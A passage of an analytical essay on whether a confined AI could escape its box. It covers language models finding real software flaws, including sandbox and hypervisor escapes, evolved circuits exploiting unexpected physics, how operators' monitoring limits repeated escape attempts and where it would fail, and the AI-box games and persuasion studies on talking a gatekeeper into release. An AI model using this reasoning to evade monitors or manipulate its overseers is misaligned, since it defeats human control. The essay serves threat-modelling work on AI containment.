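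The two studies differ most over short periods. Within three months of the first report, someone else had also reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, while RAND's figure for 90 days was below 1 percent. Herr and colleagues reject a figure that low as a general estimate. They point out that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 exploits and did not publish the data, so other researchers cannot check the result.

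They also acknowledge that the studies measured different things. RAND measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled private group has already found, whereas Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw. The private group kept flaws that were good enough to build an attack on, and these may be harder to find than the average reported bug. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs that reward people for finding bugs, are consistent with this. Different people found the same flaw 16.9 percent of the time in the most severe category and 28.1 percent in the next.

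Neither study could observe the secret searchers that governments worry about. RAND used public discoveries as a stand-in for an adversary's discoveries and called this a "weak assumption". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the U.S. government's process for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose, raises the same objection and adds that RAND's data may not be typical.

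The studies' disagreement matters less for premise 2 than their shared finding that most of the flaws one party found did not turn up again within a year. If two parties searched independently and every flaw were equally easy to find, a 13 percent overlap would mean that the second party had missed 87 percent of all the flaws.

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. If Chrome's flaws had all been equally easy to find, only about 6 percent of those with one duplicate report should have had a second. The actual share was about 20 percent, and one flaw in the full collection had eleven duplicates. Because both parties tend to find the easy flaws, the overlap makes their searches look more complete than they are. The short reporting period has the opposite effect, so 87 percent is only a rough guide.

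The operators of a box face a similar problem. They can fix every flaw their reviewers find, but this stops the AI only to the extent that the AI would have found the same flaws. Both studies also include only flaws that somebody had already discovered. Flaws that everyone has missed so far matter most for premise 2, and these are probably harder to find.

### Two searches that used unexpected physics

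Experiments with evolved circuits show how far a search can get without understanding its subject. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a block of 100 cells. This would be easy with a clock or a few external timing parts, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast for the job, and many people thought the task was impossible.

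The algorithm started with 50 random settings, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how well the output voltage distinguished them. It then kept the best setting and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the more successful settings. At first, none of the circuits could do the task. After 220 rounds, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. By round 3,500, the best one did almost exactly what Thompson wanted, and by about round 4,100 the last errors had disappeared.

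The full run of 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. The algorithm ran about 250,000 tests, though there were roughly 10^542 possible settings. It could skip nearly all of those settings because it used the scores to choose which partial successes to build on.

Thompson then found that the finished circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these disconnected cells at a constant value almost stopped the circuit from working. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

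The evolved radio from the discussion of rich domains came from a similar experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, built from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

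Other circuits in this line of work depended on equally odd features of the laboratory. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope the researchers used to observe them, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the effects they expect to matter.

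Thompson explains that engineers had ruled out such designs because nobody can calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit affects every other piece. Engineers therefore divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts can interact. This makes the work manageable, but it also creates a blind spot that the whole profession shares. In a later account, Bird and coauthors write that the radio was possible only because they had relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints. People who design boxes also divide them into parts, such as the memory, the operating system and the sandbox, and rely on each part to follow its rules.

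These experiments give premise 2 limited support. They show that a searcher with no knowledge of electronics can find a physical effect that the designers had not planned for. But the researchers gave the algorithm direct control of the hardware and a score after every attempt, and nobody was trying to stop it. The radio only received signals, and neither experiment involved getting data out of a guarded computer.

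### What the search depends on

A confined AI may have far worse feedback than these algorithms. In Thompson's earlier attempts, the score depended only on whether the output voltage was above or below a fixed threshold, and the search failed. Layzell's first attempts rewarded only proper oscillation and also failed, because random circuits almost never oscillate, so the algorithm had no partial successes to improve. He had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. An AI that tried to leak data through a side channel might get no feedback at all, since it usually couldn't tell whether anyone had received the signal.

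A search also fits its solutions to the conditions in which it took place. Thompson's circuit worked over a range of about 10°C. Its performance dropped by about 7 percent when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, although another 100 rounds of evolution repaired the damage. When Layzell replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. An AI that knows little about its box has the same difficulty, because an attack it knows to work on similar machines may fail on the one it runs on.

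The number of attempts may be limited too. An AI with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed eventually if it can keep trying forever. Now suppose that the operators notice each failed attempt with probability d and shut the AI down as soon as they notice one. The chance that it ever succeeds is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If the operators notice one failed attempt in a hundred, the AI has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before they stop it. If they notice one in ten, its chance is about 1 percent. Even fairly poor monitoring can help a great deal, as long as the attempts are visible and the operators act on what they see. But monitoring would not detect an AI that searched for flaws only by reasoning about the box's software, which it could do if it already knew the code, for example because the code is public.

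The job people give the AI largely determines how much feedback, knowledge and repetition it gets. The oracle in the battery laboratory sees only the chemist's questions and can send back only text, so it has little to help it find technical flaws. An AI that writes and runs programs sees an error message or a test result within seconds, and it may run thousands of programs in a day. Its operators cannot simply remove this feedback and repetition, because it needs them to write good code.

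## Flaws AI systems have found after people missed them

Until recently, nobody could test premise 2 on important software, because AI systems were poor at finding vulnerabilities. By December 2026, language models had found serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers, server firmware and a cryptographic design, and some of the flaws were more than twenty years old. All of these models are bounded, and their developers have published the number of runs or the cost for several of the searches.

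### The Mythos Preview tests

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests, in which researchers mostly used the model to search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, for flaws that nobody had reported. A model might remember a published flaw from its training data, so only finding an unreported one shows that it can search.

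For each run, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or to other systems. They gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw and demonstrated it. Each run focused on a different file, which made hundreds of runs less likely to find the same flaw. In almost all cases, nobody helped the model after the first prompt.

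OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. About 1,000 runs of an AI system searching it for flaws cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

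One success in 1,000 runs suggests a searcher like the one with p = 0.001 in the survival formula, who makes up for a lack of skill by looking repeatedly. The real probability could be quite different, because a single success is weak evidence about a rate. Most of the runs also concentrated on files that did not contain this flaw, so a run that started in the right place may have had a much better chance. For anyone relying on OpenBSD, the total cost matters more than the rate, because a $20,000 search found a flaw that had gone undetected since the 1990s.

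The second example is in FFmpeg, a library that most major services use to process video. It has been fuzzed so heavily that there are whole papers on how to do it. A mistake entered the code in 2003, and a rewrite turned it into a vulnerability in 2010. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years. Only a video unlike any produced in ordinary use triggers the flaw, so generated test videos had almost no chance of exposing it. An AI system that reads the code can notice that two parts of the program make incompatible assumptions. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other flaws. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the 16-year-old flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

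The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ (2026), also compares language models with older tools for finding bugs. Static analyzers, which scan code for suspicious patterns, flag so many possible bugs that sorting through them takes people a lot of work. Fuzzers find crashes without explaining them, and some of those crashes remain unresolved for months. A language model can guess at a flaw, test the guess and explain how an attacker would reach the flaw. Ptacek therefore regards searching with a language model as including both older methods.

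*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini had already used an Anthropic coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in Linux. He told a conference that he had never found such a flaw himself. A person can therefore use an AI system to find flaws that they would not find through their own skill.

The third example from April is the closest to a box. A virtual machine monitor runs simulated computers inside a real one, and cloud companies rely on it to keep customers apart even if some of them are hostile. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a monitor that companies use in production. The flaw let a program inside the simulated computer corrupt the real computer's memory. The developers had chosen a programming language designed to prevent such mistakes, but software that controls hardware has to perform some operations that the language cannot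 check. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the real computer, but the model tried to build a working exploit and failed.

It also failed to break into Linux from outside. Several thousand scans of the kernel, the core of the operating system, found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defense kept the model from exploiting any of them. It did much better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, which is the position of a boxed AI that can run programs. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain complete control.

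The April results are a poor guide to the limits of later models. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks built by a newer, unreleased model. They affected Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and the Linux attack ran code remotely without any action by the user.

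Other searches have also found flaws in isolation software. In May, the security company Calif announced that an AI audit had found 15 flaws in the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026) lists one of them as an escape from FreeBSD's virtual machine software. The flaws that Anthropic (2026) had published by November included one in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and one in runc, which runs containers. Both allowed something inside the isolated environment to affect the machine outside it.

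Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Operators who want an AI that can write complicated software may therefore get one that is also good at finding flaws, even if they don't want that.

### How many of the reports were real

Security researchers had good reason to distrust these results at first, because many earlier AI-generated reports had turned out to describe minor bugs or nothing at all (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). False alarms waste software maintainers' time. They would also make a boxed AI waste attempts on nonexistent flaws and risk being noticed each time.

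By April, security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the rest of the findings were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, though they said they could not be certain of this.

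The main problem with this extrapolation is that the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the contractors first. With a random sample of that size, the 89 percent figure would probably be accurate to within four or five percentage points. The contractors may have agreed with the model because these were the clearest cases, and the thousands of remaining reports could be of lower quality. Outsiders could not check those reports, since maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will eventually prove that it had them in April but cannot show that it judged their severity correctly.

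By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by its models over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent, as real. This measure is generous because it includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. The firms also prioritized the more serious findings, so the rate may not apply to the five in six candidates they had not reviewed.

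Maintainers' responses are a stricter test. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, more than half of them without an independent check. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. A fix is stronger evidence than a reply, because a maintainer can reply without agreeing, but few volunteers would write and release a fix for a flaw they didn't think was real. Fixes take a long time, so the final number will almost certainly be higher.

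The low rate of false alarms depends partly on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory. An automatic tool can detect these reliably when the program runs, so the model could discard its false reports before anyone else saw them. All 112 such bugs that the earlier Opus 4.6 model reported in Firefox were real. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, where a program runs normally but permits something it should forbid, such as logging in without a password. Mythos Preview found many of these too, but they were harder for both the model and the researchers to check.

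Premise 2 does not depend on whether the true total is 6,000 or 36,000. A boxed AI needs only a few flaws in the software around it to escape. The 629 flaws that maintainers fixed show that current models can find many real ones. The uncertainty matters more for estimating how many flaws would remain after a thorough cleanup.

### One firmware flaw and two AI systems

Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Most hardware makers build it from EDK II, an open-source project. In October 2026, the project disclosed a flaw in its code for loading an operating system over a network, and rated the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10. An attacker who reached a machine during this process could run code on it before the operating system's protections started. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026),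 the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

The faulty calculation dated from April 2008. Since then, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it, according to Anthropic's account as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. Researchers at the French company Quarkslab had also found serious vulnerabilities in the same package, EDK II's network code, but missed this one. They disclosed nine flaws in January 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Remotely Exploitable ‘PixieFail’ Flaws Found in Tianocore EDK II PXE Implementation*.

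Two AI systems then found it in the same year. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), a team at Google found it in May with a review system built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer looked at the result, the system compared possible findings, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the project.

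If people had been finding this flaw at random about once every 18 years, the chance of a second discovery within four months of the first would have been about 2 percent. As with Heartbleed, a change in the search is a more likely explanation for the timing than chance.

One explanation is that human reviewers tend to miss this kind of mistake and AI systems are better at noticing it. The four revisions, the audits and the fuzzing support this. But the two companies may also have looked in the same place for the same reasons. The Quarkslab disclosures had drawn attention to the package. It had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it first among its unmaintained packages. Anyone with a new tool for finding flaws had good reason to try it there.

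Neglect probably explains part of why people missed the flaw for 18 years, but it cannot explain everything, because the package lacked a maintainer only for the last three. Nobody knows how much expert attention the faulty lines received in the other 15. An audit of a large project may spend only a minute on any particular function.

The age of a flaw is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. In 2026, researchers at the security company ESET discovered that a Microsoft protection against firmware tampering had been easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) describes the technique as simple enough for a novice. A person could have found the flaw without AI by noticing some old files that Microsoft still approved.

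Some flaws can also be expected to survive for a long time. With the constant risk of discovery and average life of 6.9 years from RAND's records, about 7 percent of flaws would last 18 years and about 2 percent would last 27. Companies with thousands of findings can choose the oldest ones for their announcements. A flaw that people missed while looking hard in the right place is better evidence of a human blind spot than long survival, and the FFmpeg flaw fits this description better than the EDK II flaw.

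The double discovery may reflect similarities between AI systems as much as what people overlooked. Models from different companies learn from similar text and may search in similar ways. Anthropic expects AI systems to independently find the same flaws more and more often, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026). If their findings overlap heavily, the operators of a box could use one AI to find most of what another would find. However, measuring the overlap takes more than a single shared flaw. It would require comparing complete lists of findings, as Herr and colleagues did for human researchers.

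### The PHP flaws

On October 21, 2026, security officials warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Officials in countries including the United States and Japan told site owners to install the fix or consider going offline. Wikipedia and the message board 4chan took some services down until they had installed it. Researchers at the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe ever found in PHP, and arguably in any software.

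Both flaws had existed for decades. Sabin reports that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI credits its model with a role in discovering one of them. Because people took part, this is weaker evidence than the April tests of what an AI can do alone. It is stronger evidence that AI can help find important flaws, because governments and website owners had to act on these immediately and had no interest in making an AI company look good.

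The Wiz researchers also said that demonstrating an attack required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". People can miss such a flaw even after seeing the faulty code, because each step looks harmless and nobody works out what the steps do together. Calif had published an account of a different 21-year-old PHP vulnerability less than six months earlier. Other old flaws remained despite the attention that followed.

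### A weakness in the mathematics

These flaws are all mistakes in programs, but in July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview had helped find a weakness in the mathematical design of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signature schemes let a computer check that a message came from a particular sender. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by the U.S. standards institute NIST. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it.

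HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. It disguises a simple lattice, and an attacker has to undo the disguise to obtain the secret key. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one, which reduced the attacker's task to a standard problem in about half as many dimensions.

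For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for this version within hours on a single server. It also estimates that the work for the larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182. Both remain far beyond any real attacker's capacity, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after the announcement.

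The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person overseeing it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. A single copy might easily have missed the crucial idea. One dismissed it as unworkable, but another pursued it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked.

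HAWK's designers are impressed by the result, but they do not think the model found something people could not have found. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Ducas, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of these attacks, believes only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Ducas thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

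For premise 2, however, the last step may be the only one that matters. An attack that almost works doesn't breach a system, and people had left this one unfinished until a model completed it in 60 hours. Published research contains many similar unfinished ideas. An AI that has read most of that research has an advantage over any specialist, even if it never thinks of a new direction.

Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack applies to a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but still completely impractical. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing in Cryptography Engineering (2026), considers the two results very different in quality.

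In the AES search, the model at first would not seriously try, and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied cipher in existence. It made progress only after the researcher told it several times to look for new ideas. Experts on AES would probably have been just as pessimistic about their own chances. The model seems to have learned this pessimism, and the blind spot that came with it, from human writing.

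Models also found apparently new weaknesses in cryptographic schemes in *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of tests that Anthropic built with academics at three universities. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* quotes the paper's description of a design flaw in one scheme and an error in another's published security proof. Another test used a signature scheme called AIMer, for which researchers had recently published a sophisticated attack that the models could not have seen in training. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that no model rebuilt that attack. Every model used the same elementary method instead, and none succeeded when given only a small amount of data.

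Checking an attack can take much longer than finding it. The model found the AES attack in a week, but nobody can run that attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack is easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green warns, in a passage quoted by skybrian, that an apparent new result from a model may not be real. An AI that could not test its own ideas would also have difficulty telling whether they were right, and it could not ask researchers to check its plan to escape.

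### What a confined AI would have to do without

The containers in the April tests were boxes with no connection to the outside, yet the model found thousands of flaws because the researchers had put everything it needed inside. Isolation therefore slows a search for flaws only if it leaves the model without source code, tools, feedback or the chance to keep trying.

Source code is difficult to keep from a capable AI. The designers of a box are likely to use Linux, well-known container software and firmware based on EDK II, all of which have public source code. A model may have read this code many times in training, but remembering it is less useful than having the file, because a flaw can depend on the exact version and settings. Closed software offers some protection, but less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview copies of commercial programs without their source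 code. The model reconstructed a plausible version of the code and found flaws in browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware. It still needed a copy of each program, which an oracle that receives only typed questions would not have.

The EDK II discovery shows that a model can find a serious flaw without running anything, but using one is harder. To run code through the EDK II flaw, an attacker has to know which build of the firmware the machine uses, and an attack is only guaranteed to cause a crash. In Anthropic's tests, a crash was a sign to the model that it was making progress, but a boxed AI that crashed the computer it was running on would lose its own work and alert its operators. The virtual machine flaw from April had this drawback because the only thing it made easy was crashing the outer machine.

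An AI that can run programs may be able to avoid this problem by practicing on a copy. If the box contains the source code of its own sandbox, or the AI can write out enough of it from memory, the AI can build a second sandbox inside the first and attack that one. It can then learn from each failure without consequences. Operators can prevent this only by limiting what the AI may run, which would also hinder its work somewhat.

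Limiting the number of attempts is more promising. Anthropic's researchers launched the thousand OpenBSD runs, paid for them and collected the results. The AES attack took about a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The battery chemist would notice if her oracle used that many tokens on a question about electrolytes. If the operators also erase the AI's memory after each task, it cannot find half of an exploit in one task and finish it in the next. A service that gives an AI thousands of long programming jobs every day, with shared files, has neither protection.

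Many of the flaws would be useless to a boxed AI. The EDK II flaw matters only when a machine starts up over a network, the PHP flaws affect web servers, and the OpenBSD flaw can crash a machine but doesn't give access to it. The smaller group that matters most for a box includes the flaws in Firecracker, runc and FreeBSD's virtual machine software, and the combinations of flaws that gave an ordinary Linux user complete control. These affect the kinds of software people use to confine AI systems.

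All of these discoveries concern software or mathematics. None is a new physical effect like Rowhammer, which no model could have found by reading source code. The 2026 results therefore provide little evidence about whether a confined AI could find an unknown side channel in its own hardware, and would be relevant only if its operators let it run precise experiments on that hardware.

Premise 2 now has strong support for an AI that writes and runs code inside ordinary commercial software, because models have found flaws in that kind of software at a cost any large company could afford. The model that failed in April with the virtual machine flaw and with remote attacks on Linux is no longer its developer's most capable. The case is much weaker for the oracle in the battery laboratory, which has none of the tools and feedback that these models used. If it looks for a way out, it can learn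 more about the chemist, who reads every answer and replies, than about any other part of the scheme.

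## The human intermediary as a target of persuasion

Premise 3 is that human intermediaries do not close the routes out of a box and may themselves be a route out. If the oracle in the battery laboratory could persuade the chemist to connect it to a network, it would not need a software flaw to escape.

Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment tested the usual reply, that she can just say no.

### The AI-box role-plays

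One player plays a boxed AI, and the other, the gatekeeper, can release it. They talk over text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by keeping the AI in the box until the end. In March 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and agreed to pay $10 if he did not get out. In July, he played against David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers released him.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future players. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including ignoring logic or dropping out of character, but must keep talking until time runs out. If the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has made, the AI player decides how the test turns out. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal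 more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a transcript could tell themselves that they would have held out.

He later played three more games, after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped playing. The gatekeeper he beat in that series later said they had been curious about his methods and hadn't cared about the money. They doubted that he could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

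In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, a player known as Tuxedage described playing the AI in two games in 2013, which lasted two and a half hours and five hours. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play, with another $750 at stake if the AI got out. Beforehand, one gatekeeper gave the AI a 2 percent chance of winning and the other less than 1 percent, while Tuxedage estimated 90 and 85 percent. Tuxedage lost both games, but both gatekeepers wrote that they had come close to giving in, and they guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 or 90 percent of the time.

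Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses overall, but at least one win was as the gatekeeper, so the record overstates how often the AI got out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of a later defeat.

### What the games can support

The players selected themselves. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to use a box for superhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. But the people who offered him thousands of dollars for the later games seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage played against the highest bidders. Someone who pays $300 for a conversation probably wants it to be interesting, and may engage with the AI's arguments more than a bored security guard would.

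The experiments also had no control group, so nobody can tell how many gatekeepers gave in to the AI's arguments and how many did so out of curiosity or sympathy for Yudkowsky's position. The transcripts might help, but Tuxedage will not release them at any price. Yudkowsky's three wins in only five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and both of his losses came when the gatekeepers had more money at stake.

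It is hard to say which way having a human play the AI biases the results. A future AI might argue much better than Yudkowsky. A real gatekeeper would have far more than $10 to lose, but a real AI might also have something real to offer, which the experiment's rules forbid the AI player from doing. A real gatekeeper could also walk away from the conversation, unless the job required staying.

The games are better evidence against the claim Yudkowsky set out to refute, that no words could change the mind of someone determined to refuse. One honest counterexample refutes that claim, and there are several unless the players lied. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had been overconfident, and wrote afterwards that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded." Designers make much the same mistake if they judge their box secure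 because they cannot think of a way out.

### Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on social engineering

In computer security, *social engineering* means getting past a system's protections by manipulating the people who use it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who analyzed ways of controlling oracles in *Thinking inside the box*, considered it a serious danger even with an oracle. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasoning.

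The companion paper compares an advanced oracle to a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. The oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries within the organization. Choosing unselfish gatekeepers would not solve the problem, because the oracle could offer them a world without poverty or disease. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off, whatever it did.

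Much of this argument relies on intuition. The reader imagines being the oracle and asks whether anyone that clever could fail to get out. Its only empirical evidence is Yudkowsky's three wins in five games, all five described there as $10 games. The argument is also about superintelligence, whereas a bounded AI might write very persuasively and still know almost nothing about the person reading its answers.

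Armstrong still sees some use for boxes, since a good one would stop an oracle from escaping by physical means. Operators could also add other precautions, such as allowing only the answers "yes," "no" and "undetermined." According to the companion paper, this restriction would probably make social engineering take considerably longer.

### How persuasive language models are

Researchers have measured how far language models can change people's opinions. In December 2024, the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* found that talking to a model was generally about as persuasive as talking to a person, or slightly more so, but found no evidence that models were far more persuasive than human experts.

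*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much UK adults agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. By this measure, a chemist who can ask the AI follow-up questions is more exposed to persuasion than one who receives a single report.

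*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text to an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most of these persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

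| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

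The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This gives some support to Armstrong's idea of restricting how much an oracle can say, although even the limited AI persuaded people about as well as elite debaters.

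More claims made a conversation more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An intermediary therefore cannot rely on sensing that something is wrong and would have to check the claims.

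Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Persuasion without an invitation

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a topic with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that nearly all evidence of this kind comes from such surveys. Their review of earlier work includes a 2025 experiment with GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues. To study ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government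 payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, that is a shift in support of roughly 1 percentage point compared with 21. The secret campaign had less effect partly because the chatbot had few openings. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. But people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, so passing remarks may have little effect.

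An oracle that answers questions about electrolytes has even fewer natural openings to discuss its own release. It could raise the subject openly, but people notice open persuasion. When asked whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than an unrelated chat. Even the secret campaign raised this rating slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, and made people less willing to keep using the chatbot.

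These results may understate what a determined AI could do. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. It also had no goal specific to any one user, whereas a boxed AI might talk to the same few people every day about work that matters to them.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could get a trained person to break a rule. The participants were ordinary people answering surveys who lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. A gatekeeper, by contrast, has made a commitment in advance, knows that the AI may be trying to manipulate people, and could lose a job or cause a disaster by giving in.

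*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on their behavior. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to act. How far an AI can shift opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether it could get someone to unlock a door.

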